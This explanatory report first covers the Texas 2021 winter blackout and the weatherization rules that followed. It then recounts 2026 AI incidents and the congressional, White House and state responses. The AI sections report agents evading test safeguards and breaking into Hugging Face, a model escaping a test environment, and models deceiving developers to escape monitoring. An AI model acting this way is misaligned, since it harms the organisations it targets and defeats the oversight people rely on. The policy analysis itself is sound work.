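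The gas and electricity systems also made each other's problems worse. Freezing and bad weather caused 43.3% of the fall in gas production, and power losses caused 21.5%. Utilities had cut power to gas facilities partly because nobody had identified them as critical. King and colleagues found that 67 sites in the power plants' fuel supply chain had enrolled in an ERCOT program that cut their electricity during emergencies. But the gas shortages had begun days before the ordered cuts, so the cuts did not start them.

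### Whether frozen wind turbines were to blame

Governor Greg Abbott and other Republicans blamed renewable energy while the power was still out. King and colleagues report how much capacity was offline before and after the grid failed.

| Type of plant | Noon, February 14 | Noon, February 15 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 12,000 MW | 25,000 MW | 13,000 MW |
| Wind | 14,600 MW | 18,300 MW | 3,700 MW |
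| Coal | 1,500 MW | 4,500 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Nuclear | 0 MW | 1,300 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Solar | 500 MW | 1,100 MW | 600 MW |

Gas plants account for about 60% of the increase and wind farms for 17%. The wind figure is an overstatement, because the table counts each wind farm at its maximum output, which it rarely reaches in winter. After adjusting for wind speed, King and colleagues found that the power lost from broken or frozen turbines fell from 9,070 MW to 5,020 MW over the same 24 hours.

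Wind farms were not the main reason the grid failed, but there was some basis for blaming them. Ice had disabled many turbines in the week before the blackout, and FERC and NERC attributed 32% of the freezing problems at Texas generators to icy blades, nearly as much as to frozen instruments. Wind farms needed winter protection too, and a single rule could cover every kind of plant. The dispute over wind power therefore did not divide people over the remedy, unlike the dispute over the origin of COVID-19.

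### From advice to a mandate

After the 1989 blackout, utilities said their corrective work would cost less than $3 million in total. Texas did not require the work, and many of the plants that failed later had not yet been built.

The 2011 blackout led to a weak law. Plants had to tell the Public Utility Commission (PUC) how they were preparing for extreme weather, and the PUC had to publish a report by September 2012. The PUC could also order companies to improve inadequate plans. It produced only that one report, and King and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had followed its advice.

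In January 2014 another freeze knocked out nearly 50 generating units and brought ERCOT, the grid operator, close to ordering blackouts. That May the Public Utility Commission (PUC) proposed making companies identify and address every point at which cold could stop a plant. Luminant, the state's largest power producer, objected that every storm is different, so a fixed design limit for a plant would be meaningless. Its own generators had failed more than a dozen times in 12 hours that January. The PUC then required companies to address only the weak points they already knew about.

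Luminant was partly right, since wind and moisture can stop a plant at temperatures it would otherwise survive. But that is a reason to examine plants more thoroughly, and under the weaker rule companies were better off not examining them.

State legislators rejected several other proposals. A 2011 bill would have made the PUC ensure that ERCOT had enough reserve power. In 2013, legislators declined to raise the maximum penalty for breaking electricity rules from $25,000 a day to $100,000. A 2015 bill would have made state agencies plan for severe weather. During the 2021 blackout, an ERCOT official told The Texas Tribune that winter protection was still a voluntary guideline (*Texas leaders failed to heed warnings*, 2021).

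This time the legislature acted within four months. Plural Policy's *SB 3* (2021) shows that the Senate passed Senate Bill 3 on March 29, the House passed it on May 24, and Abbott signed it on June 8. As in Florida after the Parkland shooting, legislators were already in session. The Texas legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years, so after a June blackout it might have had to wait until 2023 unless the governor called a special session. Within days of the storm, Abbott had also asked for a winter protection mandate, and his fellow Republicans controlled both chambers.

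### What plants now have to do

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 3* (2021) covers companies, city utilities and cooperatives that sell wholesale power on the ERCOT grid, and the operators of its transmission lines. They must prepare their equipment for weather emergencies according to standards set by the Public Utility Commission (PUC). ERCOT inspects them and gives them a reasonable time to fix any violation. If they do not, the PUC must fine them up to $1 million per violation per day, 40 times the old maximum. A plant with repeated or major weather failures must hire an outside assessor.

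A plant can ask for an exception to the PUC's rule if it documents its efforts to comply, explains why it could not, and submits a plan to comply later. This may be reasonable for an old plant waiting for parts, but how much it weakens the rule depends on how readily the PUC grants exceptions.

Federal standards changed more slowly. After a cold spell in 2018, NERC wrote a standard that required plants to have winter plans but did not require specific protections. A stronger standard, EOP-012, requires owners to identify the parts most vulnerable to cold and protect them. Its main requirements took effect in October 2024. The federal standard also applies in Texas, so plants would still have some winter duties if a future legislature repealed Senate Bill 3.

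ERCOT had completed 4,588 summer and winter inspections by spring 2026 (Kezell, 2026, *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop*). In the winter of 2022–23, its inspectors gave owners time to fix problems after 75 of 774 inspections, or about 10%. In 2025–26, they did so after none of 509. The drop could reflect better compliance or more lenient inspectors, but plants' performance in later storms is a separate check.

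### The weaker rules for gas

Senate Bill 3 requires a gas well or processing plant to prepare for weather emergencies only if it appears on a state map of the electricity supply chain and the Railroad Commission of Texas has designated it as critical. Read literally, the law was also circular, because a facility had to be prepared already to receive the designation that required it to prepare. Under the commission's Rule 3.66 (*16 Texas Administrative Code §3.66*), a pipeline has to prepare only if it is on the map and directly serves a power plant supplying the ERCOT grid.

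Penalties are harder to collect from well operators. The maximum is also $1 million, but the attorney general must sue for it, and only the most serious class of violation can carry a penalty above $5,000. The rule took effect in September 2022, so gas facilities had no such rule during the first winter after the blackout. No federal freeze standard applies to gas wells, because NERC's standards do not cover them.

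The Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on Critical Infrastructure Activities at the Railroad Commission* (2025) found that the commission had carried out the required inspections. But inspectors let each operator decide which measures it needed and whether they were sufficient. Over two winters they made 8,732 inspections and issued two violations, both to facilities with no winter protection at all. They did not tell the operators of the other facilities about any weaknesses. In the same two winters, ERCOT ordered repairs after 17 of 930 inspections:

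- Railroad Commission: 2 ÷ 8,732 ≈ 0.02%
- ERCOT: 17 ÷ 930 ≈ 1.8%.

A gas well is simpler than a power plant, so the rates need not match. But if any preparation is enough to pass an inspection, passing doesn't show that the preparation will work. The commission replied that the low number of violations reflected the law's success, and that it was "unworkable" to hold such varied sites to a list of best practices, according to KERA News' *Texas promised to winterize its energy grid. An audit found big problems* (2025). The variety does make inspection harder, but the commission could write separate checklists for wells, processing plants and pipelines. The auditors recommended assessing each type of facility.

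### How the grid performed in later freezes

ERCOT has not ordered blackouts in any winter storm since 2021. Kezell's figures help show whether milder weather explains this. They include a severity score for each storm and the largest share of "dispatchable" capacity that was out of service. Dispatchable plants, mainly gas, coal and nuclear, can be called on when needed. The figures exclude wind, solar and batteries.

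| Storm | Severity score | Dispatchable capacity offline |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,886.5 | 33.1% |
| February 2022 | 323.5 | 12.6% |
| December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
| January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| January 2025 | 475 | 9.9% |
| February 2025 | 466.5 | 7.7% |
| January 2026 | 722 | 7.1% |

The best comparison is between the storms of December 2022 and January 2026. The second was only about 5% less severe, but the share of capacity offline fell by more than 60%. Plants seem to have become more reliable in the cold, because milder weather can't explain much of that drop, and batteries reduce shortages rather than the plant failures measured here. However, ERCOT runs the inspections and has an interest in showing that they work. Backup fuel and experience probably helped as well, so the weatherization mandate may not account for all of the improvement.

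None of these storms was nearly as severe as the one in 2021. The most severe, in January 2024, had a score only 42% as high. After the January 2026 storm, the energy economist Ed Hirs told Inside Climate News (*Texas' Grid Holds Up During Winter Weather*) that "what saved us was luck". ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that demand fell because cloud cover kept parts of the state slightly warmer than forecast and because schools and businesses closed. The storm still tested the grid. After adding back some measured reductions in use, ERCOT (2026) estimated peak demand at 84,558 MW, compared with an estimated 76,819 MW in 2021 if nobody had been cut off.

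Batteries barely existed on the Texas grid in 2021 but have since briefly supplied more than 7,000 MW, or 9.5% of the total. They respond within seconds, so they could have helped in the minutes when the grid nearly collapsed that year. But most can run for only a few hours. Supplying 7,000 MW for four hours would deliver 28,000 megawatt-hours, while a 20,000 MW cut lasting a full day would remove 480,000 megawatt-hours, about 17 times as much.

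In their review of early 2026, FERC and NERC credited winter standards and emergency federal orders for the national power system's strong performance. But NERC's president warned that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge", according to FERC.

### Whether repetition forced the reform

Texas adopted a mandate after its third winter blackout, which was by far the worst. ERCOT cut at least four times as much demand as it had in 2011, and King and colleagues knew of no deaths linked to the two earlier blackouts. The size of the disaster may therefore explain the reform better than the number of blackouts does. Mass shootings have recurred far more often without leading Congress to require background checks for all gun sales.

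The earlier failures probably made the law easier to pass. Investigators had already described the remedy in 2011, so legislators did not have to wait for the final federal report, which came out five months after Abbott signed the bill. Companies also could not plausibly call such cold unforeseeable, because Houston had been colder in 1989. Of the 585 generating units that had trouble in 2021, 96 also had trouble in 2011, and eight failed in all three storms.

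Repeated freezes can also delay reform if people treat a near miss as a success. ERCOT concluded that its operators had handled the 2014 freeze well and that voluntary winter preparation was working. A milder storm in 2018 seemed to confirm this. But the two storms did little to test the equipment against the kind of cold that came in 2021.

Power plants did see reform, but it came late. The rules are binding, address the freezing that investigators found, and were still in force more than five years after the blackout. The delay was costly. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the 2021 outages caused $80 billion to $130 billion in economic losses.

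Texas has kept its power grid isolated from neighboring grids. On February 15, 2021, the neighboring grid that serves much of the Midwest and part of the South imported nearly 13,000 MW from farther east, where the weather was milder. The operators of that grid and another neighboring one ordered power cuts that lasted hours, rather than days as in Texas. More connections would cost money and might bring federal regulation, which many Texas politicians reject on principle. They would also help less if the neighboring grids were short of power too.

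Texas has only partly reformed its gas system. Operators are legally required to prepare for winter, but the state has no demanding standard for judging whether they have done enough. Texas also does not require public disclosure of which gas facilities have winter protection or how they performed in past storms. Virginia Palacios, who runs the watchdog group Commission Shift, told The Texas Tribune in 2026 that there was no good data on whether the measures worked.

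## What Congress and the White House did after the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 came weeks apart. In July, OpenAI agents got around their safeguards during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also entered outside organizations' systems during tests. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction.

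These were warning events, meaning AI incidents short of irreversible catastrophe that might move governments to act. People often call them "warning shots", as three state lawmakers did in a letter about the break-in (New York State Assembly, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | President Trump orders a voluntary system for reviewing new models, and two House members publish a draft AI bill |
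| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 23 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, and news appears of a "kill switch" bill |
| Early September | Coxon resigns, and California's governor signs two AI safety bills |
| September 29 | Senate talks are reported stalled, and six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House |
| November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress, and California sues OpenAI |
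| December 3 | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |

In December, five months after the incidents, the main AI safety bills were still in committee. It is too early to call this a failure. Congress took a little over five months to pass a law after the Sago mine disaster, which was fast, and nearly 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. At the slower pace, Congress would pass an AI law in December 2027.

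### Which events moved lawmakers

The House responded quickly to the break-in. By July 23, members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). The same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

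The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were working on the bill before the break-in gave them a new argument for it. Obernolte and Trahan had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June. They spent several weeks revising it with researchers and advocacy groups, so they had a text ready when the break-in drew attention.

Three Senate leaders later began negotiating a bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation, according to a report cited by LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. They were Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Several other bipartisan efforts began in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks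 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Coxon's resignation seems to have moved Senate leaders more than the break-in had, even though it harmed nobody and so does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The evidence for this is thin and comes from anonymous sources. Congress is also normally away for most of August, which may explain part of the delay. New details of how the agents had coordinated their attack came out shortly before Coxon resigned, so the two causes are hard to separate.

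Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited the break-in when they wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. Hawley also told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and sent the company 16 questions to answer by October 1.

### Competing bills and overseers

By mid-September lawmakers had several bills to choose from, and they disagreed about who should be in charge.

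| Proposal | Main duty | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits | Commerce Department |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Build a "kill switch" into powerful models | Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Create a federal program to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Energy Department |
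| Kennedy bill | Build a kill switch into AI systems | The companies themselves |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks | No published text by mid-September | Not announced |

Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make sure it continued, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trahan preferred the Commerce Department because, unlike security agencies, it would work "out in the open".

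Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought only a very small bill could pass. He planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to approve his kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, as one did with the mine safety bill in 2010. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports him saying that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the weeks after it.

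### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed of these proposals, sets duties that grow with the size of the company. Each group in the table below also has the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
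| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Have a licensed assessor judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are good enough |

The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top group contains about five companies. It also notes that the June draft had used revenue as its only test, so a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could have trained the most advanced models without having any duties.

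An auditor would check whether a company had followed its own plan, while an assessor would also check whether the plan was adequate, which matters more if the company wrote a weak plan. Texas has this problem with gas wells, where inspectors let operators decide which winter measures they need. The bill would further limit the risk of weak plans by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every plan. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

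The July break-in would probably have been reportable under the bill, which counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but does not define the phrase. Companies would also have to report a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They would not have to report such deception if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

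The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which generally means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

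The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That could prevent arbitrary orders, but it would also limit the government, which now has other tools, such as export controls. In June the Commerce Department used those controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

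### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors and require large developers to register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee, but no one would need the government's approval to release a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that this leaves the decision to companies with a strong incentive to release.

The bill's safety standard makes that objection more serious. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose that a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

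0.01 × $5,000 billion = $50 billion.

The model would pass, despite a one-in-a-hundred chance of an enormous disaster. The figures are invented, and a regulator using the same test would reach the same answer. But a company that profits from the release has reason to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the probability of disaster.

Licensed assessors would partly answer this objection for the largest companies. They would see internal records and report directly to the Commerce Department, and they would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. They could also refer violations of the assessment rules to federal and state attorneys general, but they could not block a release themselves.

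Pre-approval would have drawbacks too. It would delay useful models, and the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire the experts it needs. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, argues that it targets a handful of companies and spares smaller ones needless red tape.

### The dispute over state laws

Preemption of state laws was a main point of dispute, as it had been for self-driving cars. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties related to catastrophic risk on AI developers. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce laws that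 apply to every business.

Safety advocates were divided. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. ARI objected that the bill would permanently restrict what states could do before the federal system was ready.

The bill's own deadlines support ARI on timing. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors, and the largest companies would have a year after the first suitable license to hire one. Even if the department issued a license on the day the rules were due, companies could wait

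180 + 365 = 545 days,

or about 18 months after the bill became law. Preemption would begin at once. Some federal duties would also start early, including reports on new models, so there would not be a complete gap. Congress could close most of it by delaying preemption until the federal rules took effect.

A state attorney general could still sue a company for breaking the federal law, unless the US attorney general was already suing over the same violation. States could therefore enforce the law even if an administration did not want to.

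### White House opposition before the election

President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" in September and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. He signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

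Their opposition mattered because each man could block legislation. Some Republicans disagreed with Trump's description. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress might then turn into law.

Democrats did not agree on a bill either. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed displacing state laws with a weak federal standard and wanted independent testing. She was not part of the Cruz–Klobuchar talks.

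Those talks were at a standstill on September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement, the committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session between the election and January.

### The June order and the September accord

The White House used voluntary measures both before and after the incidents. An executive order in June called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order preceded the Hugging Face break-in, so it was not a response to that incident. In August, officials shared an outline of the framework with a few technology companies but did not publish it, so outsiders could not judge how strict the reviews were. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its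 release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a response to the September alarm. The accord covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, were not among the six signatories.

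The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the White House published some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
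| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check, but the companies have no deadline for finishing the audits, and the commitments remain voluntary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it and could be fined if it did not. An auditor hired under the accord could still do useful work, and could start much sooner than one required by the bill, which has not passed.

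Like earlier voluntary measures, the accord could make a law seem less urgent. The timing suggests it did not stop the Senate bill, since talks on the bill had stalled by the morning of the day the companies signed. But the White House had been planning for about two weeks to meet AI executives, and some senators may have been waiting for the result. The accord's effect should be easier to see in 2027, when companies can point to their new auditors if Congress considers requiring them.

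### State laws before and after the break-in

States had acted before Congress. In September 2025, California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and which protects whistleblowers, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Scott Wiener's office. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law treats more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act uses much the same thresholds.

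New York enacted its frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), Illinois's legislature had passed a similar bill by early June 2026. The bill had become law by early September. All three legislatures had therefore acted before the July break-in.

California's law already required companies to publish safety plans when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but this did not prevent the incident. A company can accurately describe safeguards that turn out not to work. Instead of proposing a fourth law, the main lawmakers behind the three state laws asked companies for an independently verified agreement to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office.

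The clearest new laws after the incidents also came from California. On September 9 Governor Gavin Newsom announced that he had signed two bills. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to designate organizations that can assess the risks of new frontier models by January 1, 2028. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, before the incidents, though the incidents may have helped them become law. Neither requires a kill switch, which a broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required.

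These laws build a system for checking AI companies, but slowly. The FRONTIER Act could also override parts of them, because it would reserve outside auditing, among other subjects, for the federal government.

California also sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit needs no new statute and can force a company to hand over internal documents. But it may take years, and a settlement would bind only OpenAI, as the Massey settlement bound only Alpha Natural Resources.

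### The new Congress

Democrats will control the House and the Senate from January 2027, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any AI bill not passed by then will lapse.

The change gives Democrats control of committees and the schedule, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill off the House floor. Cantwell would be in line to lead the Commerce Committee, which could lead to stricter federal standards and weaker preemption. But Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. They faced a similar problem after Upper Big Branch, when their strong mine safety bill could not win enough Republican support.

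Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, are starting a House caucus on AI safety with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint House-Senate committee modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. A committee with its own staff and the authority to write legislation would be a larger change than a caucus, which has no power over bills.

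Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with them, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Whitesides argues that Congress does not have to choose between banning AI and doing nothing.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Support this broad does not guarantee a law. In 2022, 92% of adults supported background checks for all gun sales, but Congress has never required them. "Guardrails" could also mean anything from a published safety plan to a government power to shut down models, so the poll is weak evidence of support for a particular bill.

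Unlike the coal and oil companies in earlier cases, some AI companies are asking for a law. On September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". It also said it would support state bills and work with competitors on industry standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he will campaign for strong state and federal rules.

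This could help a bill pass, since opponents will find it harder to argue that the industry cannot operate under regulation. It could also let companies shape the rules. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, says technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who vote on them, and he predicts that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it".

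Companies' general support for a law is weak evidence on that charge. The provisions they accept, such as outside assessors who see internal records, and those they lobby to remove are better evidence. The January deadlines in the White House accord will fall in the new Congress's first month, so members can ask whether the six companies kept their promises.

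## Features of an AI incident that make a stalemate likely

Long before the incidents of 2026, people who worried about advanced AI disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would push governments to act in time. They also defined "warning shot" differently. One definition that AI Impacts quotes requires the warning shot itself to be a global catastrophe. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was closer to a "fire alarm", an event that need not hurt anyone but makes everyone aware that it is time to act and makes it acceptable to do so.

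### Why a warning might fail

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people recognize a warning only if they already have some idea what it would mean. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs life-support machines and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power outage and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. A commenter on the essay quotes the essayist Gwern, who argues that "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. By definition, nothing terrible happened, so a skeptic can always call the event a minor bug.

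Several incidents before July 2026 fit this argument. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state hacking group had used its model Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the next three months, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. These breaches drew even less attention.

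The essay suggests that the Hugging Face break-in got attention because it made a good story and because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. Presentation probably did make a difference. In April an Anthropic model had also escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the company described this deep in a 244-page document, and few people noticed. That model acted without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did, so the lack of a human attacker to blame is probably not the only reason the break-in got more attention than earlier attacks.

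Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that even a clear disaster would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and the response might fail to address the main danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could blame bad users or say a smarter model would have refused to help.

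Yudkowsky and Soares also cite COVID-19, which by August 2025 had not led the world to ban the riskiest pathogen research. The US funding ban of 2026 weakens that example, although it came late and does not cover other countries. A loosely related disaster has also contributed to restrictions on a technology before. Mad cow disease spread through cattle feed and had little to do with genetic engineering, but AI Impacts notes that opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after the disease appeared in people and scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. National bans followed. A disaster involving a weak AI system could likewise lead to rules for stronger systems, though the rules might not be well designed.

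### Why AI might be different

Optimists think mining disasters and oil spills are the wrong comparison because they never threatened the politicians who had to respond, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including those politicians. If leaders understood this, they might treat AI as they would a possible war, much as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

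After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the terms. People who fear extinction may agree on the goal and still disagree about how to reach it. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll of Americans in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether the country should slow down and risk falling behind.

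A second argument for optimism is that many people have not been paying attention, so an event that hurts nobody can still change their minds. Senate leaders began negotiating in 2026 after a resignation, which supports this argument. The Three Mile Island accident also supports it, since it reinforced safety rules that were already getting stricter. Pessimists seem to have underestimated how easily AI could get politicians' attention, but they could still be right about what happens next.

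### Two attempts to predict the response

Researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence have proposed conditions for a successful warning. The event must happen early enough to matter, and it must be vivid, sudden and worse than people expected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result. Someone must also have a credible remedy ready.

By these tests, an AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid enough, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and many people would want better AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power or water system would be easier to connect to AI, but it might still increase demand for AI because companies would offer it as a defense. This happened on a small scale in July. Lawfare observed that OpenAI's remedy included admitting Hugging Face to a program that gave it access to the defensive abilities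 of the models that had attacked it.

The framework counts a warning as successful only if it restrains AI development enough to reduce the risk of extinction. A law that made companies report incidents might not meet that standard, so the framework's pessimistic conclusion does not mean that every kind of law is unlikely.

Other researchers have compared nuclear accidents, damage to the ozone layer and pandemics to find out when warnings lead to international agreements. They point to five conditions: an international body that countries already trust, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests roughly align, and a remedy that is ready to use.

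| Event | International result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | The United States could fix the problem alone |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Binding protocol in 1987 | Talks were under way and substitutes for the harmful chemicals were coming |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding treaties within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and a UN nuclear agency could draft the treaties |
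| COVID-19 | Pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States | Countries disputed the cause and had competing interests |

Severity does not explain these results, since the 2011 Fukushima accident got the same top rating as Chernobyl but produced only a nonbinding international plan. Several of the conditions for reform are weak in the case of AI, because no established body has both the technical knowledge and the authority to bring the rival powers together. The comparison covers only a few famous cases, and the conditions overlap, so it is more useful for deciding what to prepare than for forecasting.

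### Who or what people can blame

The history of domestic safety laws suggests that ten features of an incident, or of the politics around it, make a stalemate more likely. Four of them affect whom people can blame.

An incident with no identifiable victims leaves nobody to testify or campaign. Bereaved families have kept collision bills alive in Congress, but the theft of a database leaves no such families to press for reform. An incident without victims can also go unreported. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to report four kinds of critical incident, three of which involve actual harm (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Other countries have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where AI incidents fall under older reporting rules, one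 that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported.

A human user or operator can take the blame, as the safety driver did after the Uber death. AI companies often have a person approve important decisions, so governments will often be able to prosecute someone instead of changing the law.

The third feature is that only the developer's records can establish the cause. After the July break-in, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, whether the instructions pushed the agents toward cheating, and whether similar incidents had happened before. The state laws require developers to report little more than a date and a short summary. The laws' fourth reporting category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe,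 so a company may need to answer these questions before it knows whether it has to report. The public might not even have learned whose agents were responsible. Saunders notes in *AIPolitics 25* that Hugging Face had not identified its attacker, so OpenAI could in principle have kept quiet.

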